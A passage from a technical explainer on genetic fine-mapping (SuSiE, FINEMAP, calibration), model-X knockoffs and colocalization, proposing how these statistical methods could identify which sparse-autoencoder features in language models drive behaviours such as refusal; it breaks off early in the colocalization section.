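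This is easiest when exactly one entry is non-zero, a special case known as single-effect regression. For each variant, the researcher compares the hypothesis that this variant has the effect with the hypothesis that none does. The Bayes factor (BF) is how many times more probable the data are under the first hypothesis than under the second. *Trans-ethnic study design approaches for fine-mapping* describes a common approximation that needs only the GWAS results. In terms of the z-score and the standard error *s*, it is

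BF = √(1 − q) · exp(q z² / 2), where q = W / (W + s²)

W is the variance in effect sizes that the researcher expects before seeing the data, and studies of disease often set it to 0.04. The shrinkage *q* lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 1 as the estimate becomes more precise.

If the candidates are equally plausible beforehand, the probability that a given one is the cause is its Bayes factor divided by the sum of all the Bayes factors. Geneticists call this the posterior inclusion probability, or PIP.

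Suppose a region has three candidates with z-scores of 6.0, 5.8 and 2.0, and *q* is 0.9 for each. The square root is then the same for all three, so it cancels out.

| Candidate | z-score | 0.9 z² / 2 | Bayes factor relative to A | PIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 16.20 | 1 | 0.74 |
| B | 5.8 | 15.14 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| C | 2.0 | 1.80 | 0.0000006 | 0.0000004 |

A 95% credible set is a group of candidates with at least a 95% probability of containing a cause. Researchers build one by adding candidates, highest PIP first, until the total reaches 0.95. Candidate A's PIP is only 0.74, so the set must also include B. A would rank first by z-score, although there is about a one in four chance that the cause is B. A would form a credible set by itself only if B's z-score were below about 5.4.

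This calculation does not use the correlation between the candidates, which matters only when there may be more than one cause. If A is the only cause, B's z-score adds no information about A beyond A's own z-score. Zou and colleagues give an example with two strongly correlated variants whose z-scores are 6 and 7. The variants' PIPs are 0.0017 and 0.9983, and would be the same at any other correlation.

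### Several causes

To allow for several causes, Wang and colleagues write the list of effects as a sum:

b = b₁ + b₂ + … + b_L

Each of the L lists on the right has exactly one non-zero entry, so there can be at most L causes. The researcher chooses L. If all but one of the lists were known, finding the last one would be a single-effect regression. SuSiE uses this fact to fit the lists in turn:

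1. Set all L lists to zero.
2. Pick one list. Subtract from *y* whatever the other lists currently predict.
3. Run a single-effect regression on what remains. This gives each variant *j* a probability α of being this list's cause, and an estimated effect μ if it is.
4. Replace the list with the products αμ, which are the average effects given the uncertainty.
5. Move on to the next list, and keep cycling through all of them until the numbers stop changing.

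In the example with four variants, suppose variant 1 has an effect of 2 and variant 4 has an effect of 1. With plenty of data, the first regression gives variants 1 and 2 probabilities of 0.5 each, so each has an average effect of 1. Because the two variants are identical, the prediction is correct whichever one is the cause. Subtracting this prediction leaves the effect of variant 4, and the second regression gives variants 3 and 4 probabilities of 0.5 each.

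Older stepwise methods also subtract one effect and then look for the next, but they choose a single variant each time. That is risky when the strongest signal comes from a variant that is only correlated with two causal ones, as in the simulation by Wang and Huang. At each step, SuSiE instead assigns probabilities across the candidate variants, and it revises earlier steps using the results of later ones.

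SuSiE can still get stuck on a solution that fits worse than another. In one region that Zou and colleagues simulated, two correlated causes pushed the trait in opposite directions, and the strongest signal came from a variant with no effect. SuSiE returned three credible sets, two of which contained no cause. To fix this, Zou and colleagues delete the variants in one set, refit the model, then restore the variants and refit from the new solution. They keep the result if it fits better. In this region, this gave two sets, each containing a cause.

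### Reading the output

A variant could be the cause in any of the L lists, so its overall PIP combines them:

PIP_j = 1 − (1 − α₁ⱼ)(1 − α₂ⱼ) … (1 − α_Lⱼ)

For example, a variant with a probability of 0.5 in one list and 0.02 in another has a PIP of 1 − 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.51.

In the four-variant example, every variant has a PIP of about 0.5, so the PIPs alone do not show that variant 1 is an alternative to variant 2 rather than to variant 3. SuSiE shows this with credible sets, building one from each list, here {1, 2} and {3, 4}. The number of sets is a rough count of the detectable causes, and the size of each set reflects how uncertain we are about which of its variants is the cause. A variant outside every set may still have an effect too weak to detect.

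If L is larger than the number of causes, some lists don't correspond to any cause. Their probabilities spread over many unrelated variants, and the resulting sets are large and useless. Wang and colleagues discard any set whose purity, the smallest absolute correlation between any two of its members, is below 0.5. The exact threshold seldom mattered in their simulations, because most sets had a purity either above 0.95 or below 0.05. Setting L to 10 worked well when there were between one and five causes.

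A set can have high purity and still contain no cause. In an example from a software guide by the Stephens Lab, whose members helped develop SuSiE, raising the purity threshold to 0.8 removed only some of the false sets. The rest contained non-causal variants that were highly correlated with each other. In *Proteogenomic links to human metabolic diseases*, SuSiE sometimes returned overlapping sets, so the researchers tried every L from 2 to 10 and kept the largest value that gave no correlated sets.

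Even a successful analysis often fails to single out a variant. *Nuclear genetic control of mtDNA copy number and heteroplasmy in humans* (Gupta, Kanai and colleagues, 2023) found 46 regions of the genome associated with the number of copies of mitochondrial DNA in people's blood cells. In 13 of these regions, no variant reached a PIP of 0.1.

FINEMAP, the other widely used method, calculates Bayes factors for whole combinations of causes, such as "variants 12 and 407 and no others". A variant's PIP is the total probability of the combinations that include it. With 1,000 variants and up to three causes, there are about 167 million combinations, so FINEMAP searches for the most probable ones rather than trying them all. In Zou and colleagues' tests, it took an average of 16 seconds per region, compared with about 5 seconds for SuSiE with the refitting procedure. An older method that tries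 every combination took about 25 minutes, even when the researchers supplied the number of causes.

### Fine-mapping from summary statistics

SuSiE originally required each person's genotype and trait value, which researchers often cannot share. Zou and colleagues showed that it needs much less. The data enter the model only through the sample size N and the quantities XᵀX, Xᵀy and yᵀy. If X and *y* are scaled to have a variance of 1, then

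XᵀX = N R,  Xᵀy = √N z̃,  yᵀy = N

Here R is the table of correlations between variants, and z̃ is the list of z-scores, each multiplied by √(N / (N + z²)). That factor is nearly 1 unless a variant has a very large effect. With 50,000 people, it changes a z-score of 6 to 5.998. R and z̃ depend only on the z-scores, the sample size and the correlations, so these are enough to reproduce the full analysis exactly.

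However, R must come from the same people as the z-scores. Researchers who lack those people's genotypes usually estimate R from a reference panel, a separate group of similar ancestry, so the result is approximate.

### When the probabilities are wrong

PIPs are calibrated if they match real frequencies, so that about 90% of variants with a PIP near 0.9 are causal. Geneticists mostly check this in simulations, where they choose the causes themselves. Zou and colleagues simulated 600 traits using the real genotypes of 50,000 people, with one to three causes per trait in the region under study. When they calculated R from the same people, about 95% of the 95% credible sets contained a cause, as they should. When they used a panel of 500 or 1,000 other people from the same population, the proportion fell below 95%, and fell further with the smaller panel. Among the best methods, the quality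 of R affected the results more than the choice of method did.

A single clerical error can also create a false discovery. For each variant, a study chooses which of the two alleles to count. If the reference panel counts the other one, all of that variant's correlations have the wrong sign. Zou and colleagues introduced this error for one non-causal variant out of 1,002, and SuSiE gave that variant a PIP of 1.00. They caught the error by predicting each variant's z-score from those of its neighbours, because the mislabelled variant's z-score was far from the prediction.

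Similar failures occur in meta-analyses, which combine several studies to get a larger sample. In *FINEMAP-miss*, Kartau and Pirinen (2025) simulated meta-analyses in which some variants were missing from some of the studies. In most PIP ranges, far fewer variants were causal than standard FINEMAP's PIPs implied.

In the simulation, each cause explained 0.1% of the variation in the trait, which gives an expected z-score of about 10 in a study of 100,000 people. Suppose only one of two such studies measured the cause, while both measured a neighbour whose correlation with it is 0.9. Doubling the sample multiplies the expected z-score by 1.41, so the neighbour's is about 0.9 × 14.1 = 12.7, compared with 10 for the cause. FINEMAP treats both z-scores as if they came from the same people, and therefore favours the neighbour. Kartau and Pirinen's new version of the method accounts for which studies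 measured which variants, and was well calibrated in the same simulations.

Kanai, Elzur and colleagues introduced SLALOM, a test that flags regions where the z-scores and correlations look inconsistent, in *Meta-analysis fine-mapping is often miscalibrated at single-variant resolution* (2022). SLALOM flagged 68% of the fine-mapped regions in a meta-analysis of 14 diseases, according to *SLALOM suggests caution with meta-analysis fine-mapping interpretation*, a news item from CGM, the genomics centre where some of the researchers work.

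Calibration can fail even when the data are consistent, if the trait has many small causes that the model leaves out. Cui, Elzur and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Improving fine-mapping by modeling infinitesimal effects* by fine-mapping ten traits in 100,000 people and again in the full group of 366,000 that included them. A real cause should keep its high PIP as data are added. Yet among variants with a PIP above 0.9 in the smaller sample, 15% fell below 0.1 in the larger one with SuSiE and 12% with FINEMAP. If the PIPs had been accurate, about 2% of the variants above 0.9 would have been non-causal. The variants that fell were also less likely to lie in stretches of DNA with a known or probable function, which suggests that many were false discoveries.

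To find the reason, Cui and colleagues simulated traits that broke the model's assumptions. Missing causal variants and genotyping errors did little harm, but small effects spread over many variants did much more. When these small effects accounted for 75% of the genetic contribution to the trait, only about 80% of variants with a PIP of at least 0.9 were causal, compared with the 97% that their PIPs implied. Even the 80% is generous, because it counts variants with small effects as causal.

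Their solution, SuSiE-inf, gives every variant a small random effect α in addition to the few large effects β:

y = X(β + α) + e

This improved calibration and reduced the replication failures, though they were still more frequent than expected from an accurate model. It also returned 42% fewer credible sets than SuSiE. Cui and colleagues recommend running both SuSiE-inf and a similar extension of FINEMAP, then using the lower of the two PIPs for each variant.

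A true finding can fail to replicate. In *Genome-wide fine-mapping improves identification of causal variants*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested SBayesRC, a method that analyses the whole genome at once. In a simulation with 100,000 people, they took the variants with a PIP above 0.9 and checked whether they exceeded 0.9 again in new samples. Only 33% did in a second sample of the same size, while 71% did in a sample twice as large. When the original sample had 200,000 people and the new one had 100,000, 19% did.

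Most of the variants that failed to replicate were probably real causes that the new sample was too small to identify. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, 97.8% of the variants to which SBayesRC gave a PIP above 0.9 were causal. Lowering the PIP threshold to 0.1 in the equal-sized sample raised the replication rate from 33% to about 80%. Cui and colleagues' result is more worrying because the PIPs fell sharply as the amount of data grew.

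### Credible sets of learned features

No published work appears to apply SuSiE or PIPs to the components of a neural network. The closest precedent is *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, which starts from the same kind of data, a table of learned features' activations and a label for each text. It screens the features with knockoffs, so it selects them individually instead of grouping correlated ones. The rest of this section is a proposal for how fine-mapping might work on a network.

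Suppose a researcher wants to know which learned features make a model refuse requests. Each row of X would be a prompt, each column a learned feature, and each entry that feature's highest activation on that prompt. The behaviour score *y* could be the log-odds of refusal, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the model refuses and the probability that it complies. SuSiE would then return credible sets of features. If candidates A and B from the earlier example were features, A might respond to requests for dangerous instructions and B to mentions of explosives. The two would often activate together, so SuSiE would put both in one set.

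How much this would add depends on how the researcher would otherwise rank the features. Some rankings use correlations, as the weights in Yap's probes did. If two features are near-duplicates, such a probe might split the weight between them, making both look unimportant, or arbitrarily give it all to one. A credible set would show that they are alternatives. It would also distinguish ten features with separate roles from two roles with five candidate features each.

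Other rankings already estimate what an intervention would do. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) uses autoencoders with 64 times as many features as the activation vector has dimensions, or 32,768 for a vector of 512. Intervening on every feature separately would take too long, so the paper estimates each effect by multiplying the slope of the output with respect to the feature by the change in the feature. A more careful version averages the slope over ten points between the old and new activations. A feature that merely correlates with the cause should have an estimated effect near zero, so credible sets would add less here. They could still be a useful check where the slope is misleading, for example when the model is so certain to refuse that small changes make no difference.

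Interpretability researchers can avoid some of the problems that geneticists face. They have all the activations and can calculate R from the same prompts as the z-scores, so they don't need a reference panel. R and the z-scores would be mismatched only if researchers combined z-scores from one set of prompts with published correlations from another, or measured some features on only part of the data. Fine-mapping also takes little computing time. *CuGen* (Kiiskinen, Richland and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of SuSiE for graphics processors that fine-maps a region of several thousand variants in under 0.05 seconds. Researchers can reuse R for any number of behaviours measured on the same prompts.

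Choosing the candidates is harder in interpretability than in genetics. Correlated variants are usually close together on the genome, so geneticists can divide it into regions and treat each one separately. Learned features have no equivalent of a position on the genome, and any two may be correlated. A researcher would have to analyse thousands of features together or group them by correlation first.

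### What would have to hold

Fine-mapping requires the cause to be among the candidates. If it is missing, its closest proxy can receive a PIP near 1. Cui and colleagues found that missing causes did little harm in their simulations, but more causes may be missing in a network. Sparse autoencoders do not capture everything in the activations, and *Sparse Feature Circuits* treats the remainder as a separate error term that can contribute to a behaviour. A researcher could summarise that remainder in a few extra columns of X, so that fine-mapping can attribute an effect to it instead of to a learned feature. Filtering the candidates can also remove the cause. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* keeps only the features with the highest average activation, which makes the problem manageable but could discard a feature that rarely activates and triggers a refusal whenever it does.

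The effects must also be sparse, meaning that a few features account for most of the total effect. If nearly every feature has a small effect on refusal, as the omnigenic model would suggest, SuSiE is likely to be overconfident, as it was for human traits, and SuSiE-inf would be the safer choice.

Fine-mapping also assumes that the candidates' effects roughly add up. Suppose a model refuses only when one feature signals a dangerous topic and another signals a request for instructions. Neither feature has a fixed effect, because each matters only when the other is active. A regression would give each an average effect that depends on how often the two occur together in the chosen prompts. Adding a column for their product would solve this, but only for pairs the researcher thinks to include.

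The form of the behaviour score matters less, because statisticians have adapted SuSiE to other kinds of outcome. *Bayesian variable selection in a Cox proportional hazards model* (2025) extends it to the time until an event. For a language model, this could be the number of turns before it complies with a request the user keeps repeating.

Prompts also need to be reasonably independent. Researchers often produce them by filling in templates, and a thousand prompts from one template carry much less information than a thousand unrelated ones. Treating prompts from the same template as independent would inflate the z-scores, just as treating relatives as independent does in a GWAS. The simplest precaution is to draw prompts from many sources and check that the credible sets stay the same without one of them.

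A PIP is the probability that a feature has a non-zero effect in the regression. That effect may not be causal, because the prompt can also influence the output by routes that the candidates do not cover. The credible sets are therefore best treated as shortlists of features to test by intervention.

SuSiE can also use unequal prior probabilities when researchers have reason to favour some candidates from the start. Zhang, Jiang and Zhao (2024) did this in *Integration of expression QTLs with fine mapping via SuSiE*. They fine-mapped the activity of nearby genes, then used the resulting PIPs as priors when fine-mapping a trait. In simulations, this found 15% to 40% more of the causes than SuSiE alone and made the credible sets 36% smaller on average. For a network, the priors could come from estimated intervention effects. Researchers should estimate these on different prompts from those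 used for fine-mapping, to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

### Settling a set by ablation

More data cannot separate two variants that always occur together. As Wu and colleagues note, each keeps a PIP of 0.5 however large the sample. The same would be true of two learned features that always activate together, but a researcher can switch off one and leave the other on. To ablate feature *i*, the researcher subtracts its contribution from the activation vector:

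a′ = a − fᵢvᵢ

Here fᵢ is the feature's activation and vᵢ is its direction. The rest of the vector, including whatever the autoencoder did not capture, stays the same. For a credible set with two members, A and B, the researcher would ablate each alone and then both together, on prompts that activate both and that the model normally refuses.

| Ablate A | Ablate B | Ablate both | Likely explanation |
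|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal drops | No change | Same drop as for A | A is the cause |
| Refusal drops | Refusal drops | Larger drop | Both are causes |
| Refusal drops | Refusal drops | No larger drop | Refusal needs both, or one acts through the other |
| No change | No change | Refusal drops | Each can compensate for the other |
| No change | No change | No change | The cause is outside the set |

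The size of the drop is also informative, because SuSiE estimates an effect for each feature. If the estimate for A is 0.8 per unit of activation and A has an activation of 5, ablating A should lower the log-odds of refusal by 4. A drop of 1 would mean that most of the effect estimated for A belongs to something else.

Results are often less clear-cut than in the table, but we can use the PIPs to combine them with the earlier evidence. Suppose the ablation results are 20 times more probable if B is the cause than if A is. B's odds were 0.26 to 0.74, so its probability rises from 0.26 to about 0.87. For B to form a 95% credible set by itself, the results would have to be about 55 times more probable under B.

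When the directions of A and B overlap, ablating A also changes the reading along B's direction. If the overlap is 0.3, removing an activation of 10 from A lowers the reading along B's direction by 3. Features that often activate together may well have similar directions, so the researcher should measure the overlap before attributing the ablation's whole effect to A. If the overlap is large, one option is to remove only the part of A's direction that is at right angles to B's.

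Researchers could also use ablation to check whether the PIPs are calibrated. They could first, as Zou and colleagues did, take real activations, choose a few features as causes, and generate an artificial behaviour score from them. If SuSiE doesn't recover the chosen features at the rates the PIPs imply, it is unlikely to do better on refusal. If it recovers them, the researchers could fine-map several real behaviours, ablate each feature with a PIP above 0.9, and count how many ablations change the behaviour as predicted. If many fewer than nine in ten did, a high PIP would be poor evidence that a feature causes a behaviour. The test would take a few hundred ablations. Geneticists can rarely run one like it, because altering a variant and measuring the result takes laboratory work and is impossible for most traits in living people.

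## Screening learned features: false discoveries and the limits of correlation

Fine-mapping works best on a region with a handful of causes. A sparse autoencoder may have tens of thousands of learned features, and sometimes a researcher just wants a list of the ones related to a behaviour, without too many mistakes in it. The usual measure of mistakes is the false discovery rate (FDR), the average share of a list that is wrong:

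FDR = E[ number of false discoveries / number of discoveries ]

The E stands for an average over repetitions of the study. A method with an FDR of 0.1 can therefore produce a list in which a fifth of the entries are wrong, as long as the average proportion across repetitions is 0.1.

*Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) introduced model-X knockoffs, a method that keeps the false discovery rate (FDR) below a level the researcher chooses. In British data on Crohn's disease, the method yielded twice as many discoveries as the original analysis.

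In this method, a discovery is false if the feature is null, meaning that the outcome *y* is independent of it given all the other candidates. A feature that is associated with *y* only because it correlates with a real predictor is null. A feature can also be non-null without correlating with *y*. Candès and colleagues give the example of two fair coins, where *y* is 1 if exactly one of them lands heads. Knowing one coin alone doesn't help to predict *y*, but the two together determine it.

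### How knockoffs work

The researcher builds a synthetic copy of each feature, called a knockoff, without looking at the outcome. Writing X for the features and X̃ for their knockoffs, the copies must satisfy two conditions:

- For any subset S of the features, swapping each feature in S with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of (X, X̃) unchanged.
- Given X, the knockoffs are independent of *y*.

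The first condition is exchangeability. For example, with three features and S = {2, 3}, the list (X₁, X̃₂, X̃₃, X̃₁, X₂, X₃) must have the same distribution as (X₁, X₂, X₃, X̃₁, X̃₂, X̃₃). Each knockoff therefore correlates with the other features exactly as its original does. Shuffling a feature's values across prompts would break these correlations, so a proxy could score higher than its shuffled copy just because it still correlates with a real predictor.

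If the features follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, there is a simple recipe:

X̃ = X(I − Σ⁻¹D) + noise, where the noise has covariance 2D − DΣ⁻¹D

D is a diagonal matrix that controls how much each knockoff differs from its original. Larger entries make the two easier to tell apart, but entries that are too large give the noise a covariance matrix that no distribution can have.

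The researcher then fits one model, such as a lasso regression, to the features and knockoffs together. If b_j is the coefficient of feature *j* and b̃_j is the coefficient of its knockoff, the test statistic is

W_j = |b_j| − |b̃_j|

A large positive W_j means that the feature beat its copy. If the feature is null, it and its knockoff are interchangeable, so W_j is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with W ≤ −t is therefore an estimate of how many null features have W ≥ t, and usually a slightly high one. For a target FDR of *q*, the threshold τ is the smallest t for which

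(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and the researcher selects every feature with W ≥ τ.

Suppose twelve features have W values of 5.1, 4.4, 3.9, 3.2, 2.8, 2.5, −1.9, 1.7, 1.2, −0.8, 0.5 and −0.3, and *q* is 0.2. The table shows some of the candidate thresholds.

| t | Features with W ≤ −t | Features with W ≥ t | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 9 | 3/9 = 0.33 |
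| 1.2 | 1 | 8 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| 1.9 | 1 | 6 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 6 | 1/6 = 0.17 |

The threshold is 2.5, and the researcher selects six features. With *q* = 0.1 the method would select none, because the 1 in the numerator keeps the ratio above 0.1 unless the list has at least ten features.

The guarantee holds for any sample size and any relationship between the features and the outcome, but the researcher must know the distribution of the features, X. This is why the name refers to a model of X.

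### A trial on learned features

Tsogt-Ochir Enkhbayar tried the method on a language model in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (November 2025). *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs* (2023) had already used knockoffs to choose concepts that explain an image classifier's decisions.

The language model was Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters, and the outcome was whether a movie review was positive or negative. Enkhbayar ran 4,096 labelled reviews from the SST-2 dataset through the model and used a sparse autoencoder to convert the activations after layer 3 into 32,768 learned features. The test included only the 512 features with the highest average activation, because estimating a covariance matrix requires more reviews than features.

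The knockoffs were Gaussian and "equicorrelated", meaning every diagonal entry of D had the same value. That value was twice the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, capped at 0.95. Enkhbayar then fitted a lasso-penalized logistic regression to all 1,024 columns and set a target FDR of 0.1.

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 features (25%) passed it. By the threshold formula, this means that at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or below. If all the features were null, the two counts should be about equal, so the imbalance is good evidence that many of the 129 carry information about sentiment, if the knockoffs were valid.

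Some of the paper's other evidence is weaker. Enkhbayar reports that W was much higher among the selected features than among the rest, with a Cohen's *d* of 1.79. But the features were selected for having a high W. Selecting the top quarter of values drawn from a bell curve centred on zero would give a Cohen's *d* of about 2.7.

The paper also concludes that the other 75% of the features are noise or spurious correlations. Knockoffs limit false discoveries but not missed ones, so failing the test is only weak evidence that a feature is irrelevant. Candès and colleagues warn that equicorrelated knockoffs miss many relevant features when there are many features to test, because the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix is then usually close to zero. If it were 0.01, a feature with a variance of 1 would have a correlation of 0.98 with its own knockoff, and the regression could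 hardly distinguish them. Near-duplicate features are the most likely to be missed, whereas a credible set would list them as alternatives.

Null features should have a negative W about half the time, and the method relies on this to set its threshold. Enkhbayar nevertheless interprets the features with the most negative W as actively misleading.

### Do the assumptions hold for sparse activations?

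According to the paper's introduction, the method controls the FDR without assuming that the features are Gaussian, but the knockoffs are constructed under that assumption. Learned features are clearly not Gaussian, since they are never negative and are exactly zero when inactive. One of the ten highest-ranked features was active on only 5% of the reviews. A Gaussian knockoff of it would almost never be exactly zero and would often be negative, so swapping the two would visibly change the data, which violates exchangeability.

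How much this matters is less clear. *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) reports simulations with 100 variables and a target FDR of 0.1. Gaussian knockoffs kept to the target when the variables were Gaussian or imitated human genotypes, which take only the values 0, 1 and 2. They exceeded it on a sparse distribution in which a random 30 of the variables shared one non-zero value in each sample and the other 70 were zero. This simulation is the closest to a sparse autoencoder, although real learned features do not all take the same value when active. Knockoffs from a trained neural network, which also matched more complicated dependencies, kept to the target on this distribution.

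Fan, Gao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* that Gaussian knockoffs can control the FDR in large samples even when the features are not Gaussian, if W depends only on means, variances and covariances. A difference in linear regression coefficients qualifies, under some further conditions. Logistic regression coefficients depend on more than these quantities, so the proof does not cover Enkhbayar's analysis. Switching to linear regression would be an easy improvement.

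A better model of the features would also help. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) bounds how far the FDR can rise when the assumed distribution is only approximately right. Interpretability researchers have an advantage over geneticists here because they can collect activations on millions of unlabelled texts and train a knockoff generator on them.

Researchers can also check the FDR directly by generating artificial outcomes from real activations, as proposed above for PIPs. *Deep Knockoffs* recommends this check, but Enkhbayar did not report one and used a single random seed for all results.

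### What a selected feature does not show

Even with perfect knockoffs, the 129 features would be those that each help predict a review's label given the other 511 features. People who read the reviews supplied the labels, and Pythia-70M was not classifying anything. A feature can carry information about sentiment that the model never uses. A study of the model's behaviour would need an outcome that the model produces, such as the probability it gives to "great" as the next word.

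As in fine-mapping, leaving out the best candidate can let a proxy take its place. The proxy would count as a true discovery, so the FDR would not reflect the problem.

Finally, a selected feature may have no effect on the outcome. Enkhbayar acknowledges this and suggests adding interventions. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same point about refusal. If a layer's activations predict refusal, we can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer produces it.

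### Probe predictions and intervention effects

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, October 2026) measures how much the two questions differ by comparing two ways to predict what happens when a researcher changes a feature.

The first uses a linear probe, which here is a regression of the model's output on the feature's reading. The probe-implied change, ρ, is the slope of that regression multiplied by the average change in the reading. The second uses the network's own gradient. If *a* is the list of activations, F(a) is the output and Δ(a) is the change the researcher makes, then the intervention attribution is

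α = E[ Δ(a) · ∇F(a) ]

∇F(a) is how steeply the output changes with each activation, so α is the estimated effect of the intervention, averaged over prompts. It is the same slope-based estimate that *Sparse Feature Circuits* uses. Guo and colleagues proved that the gap between the two predictions has exactly three parts:

ρ − α = R + O − V

- R, the Stein residual, is the error from using a slope fitted across prompts in place of the network's average local slope.
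- O, the omitted-variable term, arises because other activations vary along with the feature across prompts, while the intervention changes only the feature.
- V is the covariance between the size of the change and the network's sensitivity to it. It is zero for steering, which makes the same change on every prompt, but ablation makes a bigger change when the feature is more active.

The paper includes a small example of each. The table adds the actual effect of the intervention.

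| Activations | Output | Intervention | ρ | α | Actual effect | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* is −1 or 1 | a³ | Add 1 to *a* | 1 | 3 | 4 | R |
| a₁ and a₂ are always equal | a₂ | Add 1 to a₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | O |
| *a* is 0 or 2 | a²/4 | Set *a* to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | V |

In the last row, the probe is right, but α is twice as large as it should be. α uses the gradient at the starting point, and the slope shrinks as *a* falls to zero. The attribution is reliable only when the output is nearly linear in *a* over the range of the change.

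The middle row is the neural counterpart of two variants that always occur together. Guo and colleagues proved a general version of this problem. If an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary naturally, and we assume little about how the network responds, then observational data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. This limit applies to knockoffs, correlations and probes.

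They then tested both predictions on four models, each with one sparse autoencoder, and eleven tasks such as naming capitals, adding numbers and giving the last letter of a word. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and 1,755 others for evaluation. They selected features using FDFI, a measure of feature importance that accounts for correlations between features, with a correction to limit the FDR. They then ablated each selected feature by itself and checked whether each method had predicted the direction of the effect, excluding ablations that had no effect.

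| Model | Learned features | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Correlation with actual effect, gradient | Correlation with actual effect, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 24,576 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16,384 | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 131,072 | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32,768 | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The probe's sign agreement of 17% to 35% is below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of exactly zero as wrong. Their probe reads a feature only at the last token of the prompt, so it predicts zero whenever the feature is inactive there, even if the feature was active earlier. The low agreement therefore doesn't mean that the probe usually predicts the wrong sign.

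The correlations are a fairer comparison, and the probe does poorly on those too. Guo and colleagues also tried probes that average over all token positions, which nearly eliminated the zero predictions. On the three models other than Llama, these probes' predictions still differed in sign from the gradient's for 34% to 54% of features.

The probe also overestimates the size of effects. In a separate experiment, the researchers chose features with large probe coefficients and steered by a small amount. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times the actual effect per unit of steering. The gradient's prediction was almost exact, as expected, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small change. The single ablations are a harder test because they remove the whole activation. When the researchers steered by five times a feature's maximum activation, the gradient's prediction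 was off by more than half its own size for most of the FDFI-selected features.

Statistical screening still has some value despite these results. Guo and colleagues also selected sets of up to ten features by different rules and ablated each set on new prompts. Choosing by gradient gave larger effects than choosing by correlation or probe coefficient in all 28 combinations of model and task. It also gave larger effects than FDFI in 23 of the 28, but the uncertainty range for the average difference included zero, and FDFI gave larger effects on average on Gemma-2-2B. The researchers did not test knockoffs. The most similar method they tested was FDFI, which also accounts for correlations between features and limits false discoveries.

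### Knockoffs followed by ablation

Knockoffs can screen for features that help predict the outcome once the other candidates are known. A natural next step would be to ablate each selected feature to test whether removing it changes the outcome.

This can control false positives, but the guarantee has to come from the second stage. An FDR of 0.1 in the first stage limits the share of selected features that are not predictive, but most of the selected features could still have no causal effect. The ablations therefore need their own correction for multiple testing, as a GWAS does.

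The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is a standard solution. With *m* features and a target false discovery rate of *q*, the researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most *kq/m*, and keeps the first *k* features. The procedure is guaranteed to hold the false discovery rate at or below *q* only for certain kinds of dependence between the tests. Ablations measured on the same prompts will be dependent, but stricter versions of the procedure exist for cases the guarantee doesn't cover.

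The researcher should also run the ablations on prompts that were not used in the screening. The ablation tests are then valid even if the knockoffs were badly made. Bad knockoffs would lead to wasted ablations and missed features, but not to false causal claims.

With enough prompts, almost any feature may show some effect. Researchers should therefore test whether the effect exceeds a minimum they set in advance, such as a change of 0.1 in the log-odds of refusal.

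False negatives are a bigger problem, because a feature that fails the screen never reaches the second stage. Two near-duplicate features might both fail even if one drives the behaviour. A feature that is equally active on every prompt can't predict the behaviour, even though removing it could change every answer. Ablating features one at a time also misses those that compensate for each other.

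Researchers should also ablate features below the top few on the list, because lower-ranked features can have larger effects. In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that FDFI ranked first raised this to only 0.353, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

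When the outcome is the model's own output, gradients are usually a better first stage. One backward pass per prompt can estimate the effect of every feature, so researchers don't need to cut 32,768 candidates to 512 first. Knockoffs make more sense when there is no usable gradient, for example when the outcome is a human rating of a long conversation. They also suit researchers who want to detect something rather than change it. For example, a monitor that flags deceptive answers needs features that predict deception, whether or not they cause it.

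Researchers can estimate how many relevant features any screen misses by ablating a random sample of the features it rejected. The screen in Enkhbayar's study rejected 383. If ablating 50 of those showed that 2 affected the behaviour, the screen would have missed about 15 in total.

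## Colocalization: do two behaviours share a cause?

Fine-mapping and knockoffs handle one outcome at a time. If a researcher analyses refusal and then flattery, the same cluster of correlated features may come up for both. One feature might drive both behaviours, or two features that tend to activate together might each drive one. In the first case, changing that feature to reduce flattery would also affect refusal.

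When two traits are associated with the same stretch of DNA, geneticists need to work out whether the same variant affects both. *Bayesian Test for Colocalisation between Pairs of Genetic Association Studies* (Giambartolomei, Vukcevic and colleagues, 2014) introduced a method called coloc to test this. For example, one stretch of chromosome 1 is strongly associated with both LDL cholesterol (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁷⁰) and the activity of a gene called SYPL2 in the liver (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁰²), a match that an earlier study had reported. Coloc gave a probability above 99% that the two main signals come from different variants, which is evidence against the explanation that variants there change cholesterol through SYPL2. The cholesterol signal did match the activity of several neighbouring genes, including SORT1.

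### Five hypotheses

The basic version of coloc assumes that each trait has at most one causal variant in the region. That leaves five possibilities:

- H0: neither trait has a causal variant in the region.
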